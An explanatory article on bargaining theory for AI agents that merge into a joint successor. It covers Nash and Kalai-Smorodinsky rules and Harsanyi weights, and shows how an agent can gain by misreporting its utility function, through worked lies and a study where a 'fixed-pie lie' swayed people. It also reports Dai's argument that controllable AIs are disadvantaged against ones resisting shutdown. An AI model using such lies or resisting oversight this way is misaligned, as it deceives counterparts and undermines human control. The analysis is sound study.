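# Merging AI agents with private goals: bargaining when each side may lie about its utility function

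## How two agents would bargain and merge

In a proposed merger of AI agents, two agents with different goals jointly build a new agent, hand it everything they control, and shut themselves down. The merged agent pursues a compromise between the two original goals. Contributors to internet forums on advanced AI have discussed the proposal since 2008. The underlying theory comes from economics, where John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave bargaining its modern mathematical form.

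Suppose two AIs each control large resources and want different things done with the world. They can fight, which would destroy much of what both want. They can trade, in which case both survive but each has to keep checking that the other honours its contracts. Or they can build one successor that acts for both. Each will agree to a successor only if it expects to do better than by fighting or trading. Usually many possible successors would meet this condition for both AIs, some favouring one side's goals and some the other's, so the two face a bargaining problem over which one to build.

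### Utilities, disagreement and two bargaining rules

An agent's utility function is a numerical scale of how much it wants each outcome. The agent acts so as to make that number as high as possible, on average when outcomes are uncertain. Nash took the notion over from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and illustrated it with a Mr Smith, who may be sure of getting a Buick tomorrow, or may face a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac. If Smith's preferences among such prospects are consistent in a few simple ways, some utility function u represents them, and it treats chances linearly:

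u(X with probability p, otherwise Y) = p · u(X) + (1 − p) · u(Y)

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Doubling every number, or adding ten to each, leaves Smith's preferences unchanged. So if one agent gains 3 and another gains 2, the first has not necessarily gained more, and a rule that equalised the two gains would depend on an arbitrary choice of units. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that an equal split of gains makes sense only where the parties share some currency, such as money, that is worth the same to both.

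The disagreement point (d₁, d₂) is the utility each side gets if they make no deal. For two AIs, it might be the expected result of a war, or of each going its own way. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities (u₁, u₂) that some agreement could deliver. Agreements may include lotteries, so parties who could agree on X or on Y could also agree to toss a coin between them. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set also lies in the set. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other feasible outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other. The Pareto-optimal outcomes form the Pareto frontier, the outer edge of the set. A bargaining solution is a rule that takes the two utility functions and the disagreement point and returns an outcome.

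The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash derived the product from four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. The outcome should be Pareto-optimal. If the situation is the same from both sides, both parties should gain the same amount. Changing the units of either utility function should not change the outcome. And if the parties would choose an outcome from a set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

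The proof starts by setting the disagreement point at zero and rescaling both utility functions so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would raise the product above 1, and convexity guarantees that the step is feasible. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two parties and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the square were the set of options, symmetry and Pareto-optimality would make (1, 1) the only possible solution. Shrinking the square back to the real set removes only options that the parties did not choose, so (1, 1) is still the solution.

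Nash applied the rule to two barterers, Bill and Jack, who own nine goods between them and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. In the example's utilities, Bill gains 20 and loses 8, for a net gain of 12, while Jack gains 9 and loses 4, for a net gain of 5. The product of their net gains is 60, and no other bargain has a higher one.

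A quarter of a century later Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms singles out a different rule. They gave up the condition about irrelevant alternatives and asked instead that a party whose best possible outcome improves should not end up worse off for it. Let u₁* be the most that party 1 could get under any feasible agreement, and u₂* the same for party 2. In the formulation of *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where the gains stand in the same ratio as the best achievable gains:

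(u₁ − d₁) / (u₂ − d₂) = (u₁* − d₁) / (u₂* − d₂)

Each side thus gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) calls that fraction β and describes the rule as finding the largest β for which (1 − β)d + βu* is feasible.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules can give different results even in a simple case. Suppose two agents divide one unit of energy, each valuing it by the amount, and get nothing if they disagree. Both rules give each agent half. Now suppose the second agent can store no more than half a unit. The Nash solution is still half each, because that division remains possible and the limit only removes alternatives to it. Kalai-Smorodinsky divides the energy in proportion to the most each agent could get, which is now 1 and 0.5, so the first agent gets two thirds and the second one third. Whether that is fairer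 is open to dispute. Each agent does better under a different rule, so they would also have to bargain over which rule to use.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* also raises a harsher objection to Kalai-Smorodinsky. If one player can gain only when nobody else does, the rule leaves everyone at the disagreement point, however much the others could have gained. But a lottery, such as a coin toss between "only I gain" and "only you gain," gives both sides an expected gain, so the objection has little force when the AIs can commit to the result.

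### Dividing matter and energy

Two agents, A and B, have to divide one unit of matter and one unit of energy. A values all the matter at 0.8 and all the energy at 0.2, while B values the matter at 0.2 and the energy at 0.8. Both value fractions in proportion. Without a deal, both get nothing. If both report these values honestly, some of the possible divisions are worth the following to each agent.

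| Division | A's utility | B's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each resource to each agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Matter to A, energy to B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Matter and half the energy to A, the rest to B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Everything to A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy to A, matter to B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The Nash solution gives A the matter and B the energy, for a utility of 0.8 each. An even split of both resources would have given them 0.5 each, so each gains 0.3 because their tastes differ. Kalai-Smorodinsky leads to the same deal. Either agent could get at most 1, by taking everything, so the rule picks the highest point at which the two utilities are equal, which is again (0.8, 0.8).

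The answer is clear-cut because of the frontier's shape. If A starts with everything, giving B all the energy lowers A's utility by only 0.2 and raises B's by 0.8. A then has only matter left to give, which lowers A's utility by 0.8 for every 0.2 that B gains. The frontier is two straight lines that meet in a corner at (0.8, 0.8), and a wide range of rules will select that corner.

### From trade to merger

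The idea that AIs might settle such a problem by merging goes back to SL4, a mailing list on the future of advanced AI. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two corporations that want to cooperate. Corporations that trade spend money on haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these losses but adds agency costs, the expense of getting managers and employees to act for the owners. Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid agency costs too, by creating a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would have to check the new one once, during its construction, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

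Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs might merge, deal by deal, into a single agent with a weighted average of everyone's goals. AIs that could not merge might still rewrite themselves to share one combined utility function, with a trusted third party to verify the change. That process could stall when only two such groups remain, because nobody is left to act as the third party.

The proposal needed a workable way to check the new machine during construction. Tim Freeman supplied one while thinking about a related problem, how an AI could prove to a stranger what program it runs. Showing the stranger a listing proves little, because the machine may be running something else. Freeman suggested that the AI and the stranger build the AI's replacement together, so that both can see which code goes in. The original AI then hands its resources to the replacement and shuts down. Dai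 later pointed out on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion continued, that the procedure becomes a merger if the other party, also an AI, gives its resources to the same new machine and shuts down too. Dai called the technology secure joint construction.

In the versions that LessWrong contributors went on to discuss, a merger has four steps:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint successor, by any means of communication they like.
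2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They transfer their resources to it, preferably bit by bit.
4. Both originals shut down, and the successor pursues the combined goals.

The handover is the obvious time to cheat, because an AI that transfers its resources first has nothing left if the other keeps its own. Dai proposed building the protection into the successor. If B fails to transfer, the successor behaves exactly as A would have, and if A fails to transfer, it behaves as B would have. It carries out the compromise only when both have transferred, so transferring is no riskier than keeping the resources. Sceptics replied that one side would still be tempted to stay on during a shutdown meant to be simultaneous, and that nearly every human business deal involves some cheating that nobody foresaw. Defenders answered that superhuman designers could devise a far more secure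 procedure than forum participants could. That may be so, but nobody in the exchange produced a working protocol for physical machines.

Dai later considered, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, what would follow if AIs could merge easily. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans could live safely among far more capable machines as long as the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that machines able to merge their utility functions would not need laws among themselves. Dai also argued that AIs under human control would lack an advantage their competitors have, because an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that does not.

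### Why the merged agent maximises a weighted sum

Dai's first message assumed that the successor should maximise a weighted average of the two utility functions, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports that choice. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, NeurIPS 2018) states the theorem for an agent acting for two parties. If the parties have the same beliefs about what each policy (a full plan of what to do in every situation) would lead to, then a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

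The successor must maximise some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, or else another policy could give one party more without giving the other less. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a short geometric proof. The successor can pick between policies at random, so the set of expected utilities it can deliver is convex. Through any point on the outer edge of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line fixes a pair of weights, and the point maximises the sum with those weights.

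Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. In the matter-and-energy example, suppose w is the weight on A's utility and 1 − w is the weight on B's. The merged agent gives the matter to A's purposes if 0.8w is more than 0.2(1 − w), which holds for any w above 0.2, and it gives the energy to B's purposes for any w below 0.8. Because the frontier has a sharp corner at this division, every weight between 0.2 and 0.8 produces it, and A and B would get the same outcome whether they settled on 0.3 or 0.7.

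Where the weights do matter, a bargaining solution can set them. With the disagreement point at zero, the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each side's weight is one divided by its gain. This follows from the step in Nash's proof that rescales the solution to (1, 1). A and B both gain 0.8, so they get equal weights. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so a merged agent acting for them would weigh Bill's utility against Jack's as 5 to 12. It could then give each good to the person with the higher weighted utility for it. The pen counts for 5 × 10 = 50 with Bill and 12 × 1 = 12 with Jack, so Bill gets it. The ball counts for 5 × 2 = 10 with Bill and 12 × 1 = 12 with Jack, so Jack gets it. This method allocates all nine goods as the Nash solution does. Bill's smaller weight partly corrects for the larger numbers on his utility scale, which come from an arbitrary choice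 of units.

The recipe fails when the frontier is flat. Suppose A and B have only one unit of energy to divide, and each one's utility equals the amount it receives. The frontier is then a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent among all divisions, including those that give one party nothing. With a weight of 0.51 on A's utility, A gets everything. No fixed pair of weights makes the agent prefer the even split that both bargaining rules recommend.

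Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, had encountered this problem two months after the original proposal. One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if they fought a ruinous war or converted half the universe each, so both could gain from a deal. A successor that maximised the sum of the two utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, however small the difference. The AI with the slightly worse chance would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both could accept a successor that gave each goal a chance near 50%, but an agent that maximises a fixed sum will never prefer a coin toss between two goals to the better of the two. Dai concluded that rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational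 agent but agree to merge into one that is irrational by the standards of ordinary decision theory.

A milder solution, from later discussion on LessWrong, is to hold the lottery before building the successor. The parties bargain over a probability distribution over weights, draw from it once, and build an agent with the weights they drew. With a fair coin, they would build either a pure paperclip maximiser or a pure staple maximiser. After the draw, the agent is an ordinary, rational maximiser. Critch's formal model includes the same device. The machine stores a random number before it receives any input and uses it to choose between policies "once and for all".

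The odds need not be even. Suppose a war would give the paperclip AI a 30% chance of reaching its goal and the staple AI a 50% chance, with a 20% chance of leaving both with nothing. If the successor is certain to reach whatever goal it pursues, merging saves those 20 points, and the Nash solution divides them equally. The parties should therefore draw paperclips with 40% probability and staples with 60%.

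### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared beliefs, and the second example in Dai's September message shows how a merger can fail without them. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs a dollar, which would be worth 2 units of utility if spent elsewhere, and the contents of the safe are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they believe in different combinations. Separately, each would try its own, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged agent with the average of their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from a try, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs can predict this, so neither will merge.

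Critch worked out what a Pareto-optimal merged agent does in such cases. His later paper with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell illustrates the answer with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split the cake or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and 10% that it will look green, while Bob believes the opposite. The colour doesn't affect either person's utility. A robot that maximised the plain sum of their utilities would always split the cake, since 20 + 20 is more than 30, and each would get 20. A robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Alice would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so would Bob. Both expect to do better than by splitting the cake, because the arrangement is a bet on the colour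 that each thinks they will probably win.

The general rule has the form of a recursion, a condition that the policy must satisfy at every step given what it will do at later ones. Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights, each action it takes maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations so far) · E₁[u₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations so far) · E₂[u₂]

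P₁ is the probability, under party 1's original beliefs, of the machine's observations so far, given its past actions, and E₁[u₁] is the utility that party 1 would now expect from the action under its own beliefs. Unlike Harsanyi's formula, this one evaluates each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, without averaging the two sets, and its weights change with the observations. In the cake case, the weights start equal and become 0.9 and 0.1 after a red reading, which is enough for the robot to give Alice the whole cake. A second, independent reading of the same kind would make the ratio 81 to 1. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, the weights stay fixed, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

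The proof uses an imaginary world in which the toss of a hidden coin, weighted w₁ to w₂, has picked one of the two parties at the outset. The chosen party's beliefs about the world are correct, and only its utility counts. An ordinary rational agent in that world would maximise expected utility and update its beliefs about the coin as evidence came in. Its behaviour is the Pareto-optimal policy for the two real parties, and the probabilities it assigns to the two outcomes of the toss are the parties' changing weights.

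In the safe example, the rule evaluates each guess using the beliefs of the AI that made it. If the contents go to whichever AI guessed right, each guess looks worth 2.7 against a cost of 2, and the merger no longer destroys the value that each side saw in going alone. However, if one party's beliefs predict badly, the successor will gradually come to serve the other party almost exclusively. The losing party will have agreed to this in advance because it expected its own beliefs to predict well.

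The result assumes that each party knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows it, and so on, and has already adjusted its own beliefs accordingly. Critch describes this assumption as critical. Real negotiators learn from each other's offers as they talk, and Critch left to future work the problem of how to reach such common knowledge or do without it.

### Choosing a deal and making it stick

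Merging involves two separate problems, bargaining and enforcement. Bargaining settles which Pareto-optimal outcome the parties will aim for, and enforcement ensures that nobody takes the benefits and then defects. Joint construction is a tool for enforcement. Dai wrote on LessWrong that its aim was to do away with courts, and that some other process would have to produce the agreement.

Economists and computer scientists have studied another tool for the same purpose, called program equilibrium. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld explains the set-up in an episode of the podcast AXRP, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Each player submits a computer program to play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, where both do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. Each program receives the other's source code as input and can use it to decide whether to cooperate. A program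 could base its choice on something arbitrary, such as whether the fifth character of the other's code is an "a", or on whether the other program looks cooperative.

Forum contributors found that this arrangement and merging can enforce the same deals. They modeled a merger as a game in which each side names a joint plan, which may include lotteries, and a fallback. If the plans match, the joint machine carries out the plan, and if they differ, each side plays its fallback. A side's security level is the most it can guarantee itself, whatever the other does. Any plan that gives both sides at least their security level can be stable, because each can choose a fallback that holds the other down to that level, and then neither gains by naming a different plan. A plan that gives either side less can't be stable, because that side would do better alone. Programs that read each other's code can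 reach the same set of outcomes.

This helps with enforcement but not with bargaining. A and B get nothing without a deal, so their security levels are zero, and every division of the matter and energy passes the test. The machinery would enforce the Nash solution, which gives each agent 0.8, just as reliably as the wasteful even split or a deal in which A takes everything.

People have disagreed about whether bargaining or enforcement is the bigger obstacle. Some hold that enforcement will be easy for AIs and that bargaining is harder, above all because nobody has found a clear way to distinguish it from extortion. If a paperclip maximiser has a button that would destroy half of what the other side values, the other side's disagreement utility (what it would get without a deal) falls, and the merged agent will make more paperclips. One critic objected that this rewards building the button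 and so invites an arms race. The reply was that two capable AIs would predict the result of the race and agree to terms that reflect it, without running the race. Others think that enforcing deals is usually harder than making them, at least among humans, so easy enforcement alone would change a lot.

Predicting how a race or a war would end requires facts about weapons and resources. Each side may hide these, but outside observation can provide some evidence about them. The other input to the bargain, each side's utility function, is harder to observe. Nash assumed that each party "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", and Critch's common-knowledge assumption plays a similar part. The Nash product, the Kalai-Smorodinsky ratio, Harsanyi's weights and the recursion all take u₁ and u₂ as given. In an actual negotiation, A has only B's word for u₂, and B can often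 get a better deal by misstating it. If they build the successor together, A can confirm that it will maximise the agreed function, but not that B reported its utility function truthfully.

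## How a false report changes the deal

In the matter-and-energy example, A values the matter at 0.8 and the energy at 0.2, B has the opposite preferences, and each agent gets a utility of 0.8 if both report honestly. Suppose A reports honestly but B, which still mainly wants energy, pretends to care a good deal about matter too, so that leaving the matter to A looks like a sacrifice.

### Lying about matter and energy

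B claims to value the matter at 0.6 and the energy at 0.4. A still appears to be the keener of the two on matter, since its values stand at 4 to 1 and B's claimed values at 1.5 to 1. An efficient deal therefore gives B all the energy before it gives B any matter. Let m be the fraction of the matter that goes to A. A's utility is 0.8m. B's claimed utility is 0.4 for the energy plus 0.6(1 − m) for the rest of the matter, which comes to 1 − 0.6m. The Nash solution maximises

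0.8m × (1 − 0.6m)

and the maximum is at m = 5/6. B gets all the energy and one sixth of the matter. Its true utility is 0.8 + 0.2/6, or 0.83, while A's falls to 0.67. The lie gains B 0.03 and costs A 0.13.

More generally, if B claims to value matter at b, where b is between 0.5 and 0.8, A gets a fraction 1/(2b) of the matter. As b approaches 0.8, which is A's own value for matter, that fraction falls to 5/8, B's true utility approaches 0.875 and A's approaches 0.5. Claims of 0.5 or less change nothing, because A then keeps all the matter. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, even a slight exaggeration pays, because in this example the rule equalises the two reported utilities, which gives A a fraction 1/(0.8 + b) of the matter. A claim of 0.6 would then give B a true utility of 0.86.

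B can hurt itself by exaggerating too much. If it claims to value matter at 0.9, it appears to value matter more than the other agent does, and the Nash solution gives it 5/8 of the matter and no energy. B's true utility is then 0.125.

The worst results come when both agents lie. If each claims the other's preferences, the rule gives A the energy and B the matter. Each agent gets 0.8 according to its reported utility function but only 0.2 according to its true one. Smaller lies can do the same damage. If A claims to value the two resources equally and B claims 0.6 for matter, B still appears to value matter more than A does, so each agent again gets the resource it values less.

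| A's claim for matter | B's claim for matter | Division under the Nash solution | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.2 (honest) | Matter to A, energy to B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.6 | 5/6 of the matter to A, the rest to B | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.79 | 63% of the matter to A, the rest to B | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.9 | 5/8 of the matter to B, the rest to A | 0.5 | 0.125 |
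| 0.5 | 0.6 | Energy to A, matter to B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Energy to A, matter to B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

### Armstrong's three results

In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, a contributor to LessWrong, gave a picture proof that a very broad class of bargaining rules cannot remove the temptation to lie. The proof covers any rule that depends only on the reported utilities, always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome, and treats the two parties alike when their situations are symmetric.

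Two players, X and Y, have five options, written as pairs with X's utility first: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55). By symmetry and Pareto-optimality, the rule must choose (0.95, 0.95). But Y falsely claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to it. The reported Pareto frontier now consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and the other from there to (1, 0). If the rule picks a point on the upper line, short of (0.95, 0.4), Y profits, because it gets a lottery between options that it really values at 1 and 0.95. A rule that never rewards liars would have to pick from the lower line.

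In another situation the true options are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the rule must choose (0.55, 0.55). This time X lies, claiming that (0.6, 0.4) is worth 0.95 to it and that (0.4, 0.6) is worth 0.6. The reported options are now the same five as after Y's lie, so the rule must again pick from the lower line. In true utilities, that line runs from (0.6, 0.4) to (1, 0), so X gets at least 0.6 anywhere on it, more than the 0.55 it would have got by being honest. The rule therefore rewards one of the two liars whichever line it uses.

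A rule that equalises the reported utilities would reward Y for lying. It would choose (0, 1) with probability 11/31 and the option whose utility Y had understated with probability 20/31, giving each side a reported expected utility of 19/31. Y's true expected utility would be 11/31 + 0.95 × 20/31 = 30/31, or about 0.97, compared with 0.95 for honesty. Under the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero, the same lie would give Y only 0.958.

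These gains are small, and the proof establishes only that some such situation exists. Two years later, Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, asked how bad the problem could get. He first showed that fixing the disagreement point from outside, instead of calculating it from the reports, does not make a rule safe. The picture proof never shifts or rescales anyone's utilities, so it applies equally in that case.

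Armstrong then showed that, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can get any single option that both sides truly prefer to disagreement. The liar reports such low utilities for all the other options that it appears to prefer no deal to any of them. In the matter-and-energy example, B could claim that it would accept only the division that gives A 1% of the matter and B everything else. The true utilities of that division are 0.008 for A and 0.998 for B.

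Because the rule can also choose lotteries, B has to exaggerate a lot. Suppose B reports its chosen division as worth 1 and no deal as worth 0. Adding a small chance of "everything to A" would raise A's tiny utility by a large proportion, and this would raise the Nash product unless B's reported utility fell just as steeply. B would therefore have to report "everything to A" as −123 or lower. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the liar must also keep its best possible outcome looking as good as before, for instance by pretending to love something the other side hates, and revalue its chosen outcome so that the split looks equitable. Armstrong thought the result especially bad for Kalai-Smorodinsky, which gives up maximising anything in order to be fair, yet fails to protect the honest party. If both sides lie in this way, they usually end up at the disagreement point.

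Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* (2014) extended the result to every bargaining solution. The proof holds A's honest report fixed and considers the outcome that the rule returns for each utility function B could report. If B knows A's utility function, it can get any of these outcomes by reporting a function that leads to it.

The result is true almost by definition, but it shows where to look for protection. The harm a liar can do depends on the menu, and under some rules, such as drawing lots for who decides everything, an honest report already gets an agent its favourite item. The range of possible reports also matters. Under the Nash solution, B can get at most about 0.875 if it can report only how much it values each of the two resources, but 0.998 or more if it can report any preferences over divisions.

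### When both sides distort

Economists had studied the restricted kind of menu decades earlier. Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979) analyses two parties who use the Nash solution to divide a single good. Everyone knows that both parties want as much of it as possible, so they can lie only about their attitude to risk. Their reported utility functions must be concave, which means that each extra bit of the good adds no more utility than the last. A party with such a function never prefers a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain.

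The Nash solution penalises aversion to risk. Suppose two parties divide one unit of a good. One party's utility equals its share, and the other's is the square root of its share. If the risk-averse party's share is x, the Nash solution maximises √x × (1 − x), which gives that party 1/3. If it claimed a linear utility function, it would get half. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarises the general finding that each party does best, whatever the other reports, by declaring the least concave function consistent with its known preferences. With one good, that function is linear, so both parties report linear utilities and divide the good equally.

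In the square-root case, the lie reduces the risk-neutral party's share from two thirds to a half. No lie can reduce it further, because the Nash solution gives each party at least half of its reported maximum utility, and an honest party's reported maximum is its true one. Sobel discovered this property, and Gómez (2003) proves it in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*. It follows from a step in Nash's own proof, which shows that once the solution is rescaled to (1, 1), no feasible point has u₁ + u₂ above 2. If getting nothing is worth 0 to each party, as disagreement is, then getting everything is worth at most 2, which is twice what each party gets at the solution.

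This is why A's utility never fell below 0.5 in the example as long as A was honest and B lied only about the relative value of matter and energy. Armstrong's liar pushes the other side's utility below the floor by claiming that a deal in which the other side gets everything would be worse for the liar than no deal. The economists' models rule out that claim, because in them a party that gets nothing is exactly as well off as it would be without an agreement.

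The liar's gain is also limited. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) uses earlier work to show that, when agents divide uniform goods to maximise the product of their utilities, no agent can more than double its utility by lying. B's best lie about matter and energy raises its utility by about 9%.

Crawford and Varian's parties could lie only about their attitudes to risk. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) lets them lie about their tastes as well. Two parties divide any number of goods, and each reports a concave utility function that increases with the amount of every good, along with a suggestion for breaking ties. No single report is now best against everything the other side might report, so Sobel looked for Nash equilibria, pairs of reports where neither party would gain by changing only its own. For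 a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, any "constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium" for the parties' true utilities is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium in false reports.

The phrase describes an imaginary market in which both parties have the same budget and each good has a price. Each party buys what it truly likes best within its budget, but no more of any good than exists. The market is in equilibrium if the purchases exactly use up the goods. Kıbrıs adds the partial converse that, whenever both parties report linear utilities and their reports are in equilibrium, the outcome is one that this market could have produced.

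In the matter-and-energy example, let all the matter cost p and all the energy cost 1 − p, and give each agent a budget of 0.5. If p is 0.5, A buys all the matter, B buys all the energy, and each gets a utility of 0.8. In the corresponding false reports, both agents claim to value the two resources equally. Many divisions then tie, and the agents' tie-breaking suggestions select the one that gives A the matter and B the energy. Neither agent can do better by changing its report. If B exaggerated its interest in matter, for example, it would get the matter but lose the energy.

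If p is 0.6, A can buy only 5/6 of the matter, which is what it got when B claimed a value of 0.6. B's feigned interest works like a rise in the price of what A wants to buy. *Nash equilibria in Fisher market* (2010) finds the same trick in an actual market model, where a buyer can shift prices in its own favour by feigning different tastes. Every p from 0.2 to 0.8 corresponds to an equilibrium. At one end A gets 0.875 and B gets 0.5, and at the other end the figures are reversed. All these outcomes are Pareto-optimal by the agents' true utilities, and none leaves either agent worse off than an even split of both resources.

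That outcome is far milder than Armstrong's prediction that two liars will end up with no deal. One reason is that the parties are limited in what they may report. The other is that the result assumes equilibrium, in which each side's report is the best it can make given the other's. When A and B each claimed the other's tastes and got 0.2, they were not in equilibrium, since either could have secured at least 0.5 by telling the truth. But agents who must report once, without seeing each other's reports, may well make this mistake. Some equilibria are also less benign. Sobel found others in which the parties report non-linear functions, and Kıbrıs warns that manipulated outcomes may not even be Pareto-optimal.

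In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel later obtained the same kind of equilibrium for a rule that puts every utility function on a common scale and then maximises the sum. This rule is closer to Dai's original proposal for a merged agent. Without the common scale, B could get its way just by multiplying all its reported utilities by ten.

Gómez questions whether it is reasonable to restrict what the parties may report. An arbitrator could insist on concave functions, but without one, as when two AIs negotiate a merger on their own, a party that is already lying can also pretend to enjoy risk. In Gómez's version of the game, if the reports make the feasible set non-convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. The game then has a range of equilibria instead of one. In the square-root case, the risk-averse party could get anywhere from a quarter to half of the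 good. A party that can commit to its report first can choose the point it likes best in this range, so each side would want to commit first.

### What the liar has to know

B gains from lying only if the value it claims for matter is below A's true value, so B has to know A's true value. Suppose B thinks that A's value for matter is either 0.6 or 0.8. If B claims slightly less than 0.6, it gets a share worth about 0.83 to it in either case. If it claims slightly less than 0.8, it gets 0.875 when A's value is 0.8. But when A's value is 0.6, B appears to value matter more than A does, and it gets 5/6 of the matter and no energy, which is worth only 0.17 to it. The higher claim is the better choice only if B is more than 94% sure that A's value is 0.8. If there is a serious chance that A's value is as low as 0.5, B has little reason to claim more than 0.5, and a lie that stays at or below 0.5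 has no effect.

Armstrong left open whether lying is still rational for an agent that doesn't know its partner's preferences, and whether a liar with good but imperfect knowledge could exploit its partner by more than a little. In this example the answer depends on how much worse overshooting is than undershooting, and it is much worse. The liar also has to know which options are available. In the Armstrong-style lie, B marks down every option except one, and overlooking a single option could spoil the lie.

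Finally, A has to believe the report, and the lies that gain the most are the hardest to believe. A could easily accept that an agent cares somewhat more about matter than about energy, but would have reason to doubt an agent that claims to want exactly 99% of the matter and to regard any other division as 123 times as bad as that one is good.

### Experiments with a plausible lie

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), looked for lies that were both profitable and believable to human negotiators. People often assume that the other side wants the same things they do, so that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Psychologists call this the fixed-pie bias. A negotiator who tells the study's "fixed-pie lie" exploits this bias by claiming to have exactly the same preferences as the opponent.

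In the study's main illustration, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each fruit is worth $5 to him. She wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and gives him the other apple and all the oranges, for $20 each. If she claims to like all fruit equally, she can propose to take the three apples and leave him the three oranges. He gets $15, which looks like half of a $30 total, but she gets $30. B misleads A in the same way when it claims to value matter as A does.

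The formal analysis assumes that negotiators can rank the issues but can't put exact numbers on them. Under that assumption, if all the issues come in the same number of units, copying the opponent's ranking is the best lie. The researchers checked all 14,400 combinations of rankings for two parties with five issues. When the liar knew the opponent's ranking, lying never did worse than honesty. If the parties could divide each issue as finely as they liked, lying always did better, except when their interests really were opposed.

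Gratch and colleagues also simulated negotiations in which the agent had to ask questions to discover the opponent's ranking, and had to make a statement about its own preferences after each answer. The two parties had exactly opposite rankings. One agent told the fixed-pie lie by agreeing with each preference the opponent expressed. Another chose statements that would tell the opponent as little as possible, and a third was honest and helpful. Both lying agents beat the honest one when they asked only a few questions, and the fixed-pie lie did best when the agent asked enough to learn the full ranking. With an intermediate number of questions, honesty sometimes came out ahead. An agent can also lie too early. If it pretends to love apples and then finds that the opponent dislikes them too, it must either take the apples or admit the lie.

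The researchers then tested the lie on 75 people recruited online. Each participant read a dialogue in which an imaginary opponent discussed a basket of fruit and then made an offer. The offer was always the same, but the opponent either told the fixed-pie lie, stated its preferences honestly, or asked questions and revealed nothing. Participants accepted the liar's offer 88% of the time, the honest opponent's 58% of the time and the questioner's 56% of the time. On a five-point scale, they rated the offer's fairness at 3.73 when it came from the liar, 2.81 from the honest opponent and 3.04 from the questioner. They trusted the liar about as much as the other two.

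The honest opponent in this experiment let participants see that it was keeping most of the benefit for itself, and many turned it down for that reason. The result shows that a false report can make people accept an unequal deal they would otherwise resist, at least in a scripted exchange with nothing at stake. It does not mean that a fair and honest offer would have lost to the liar's.
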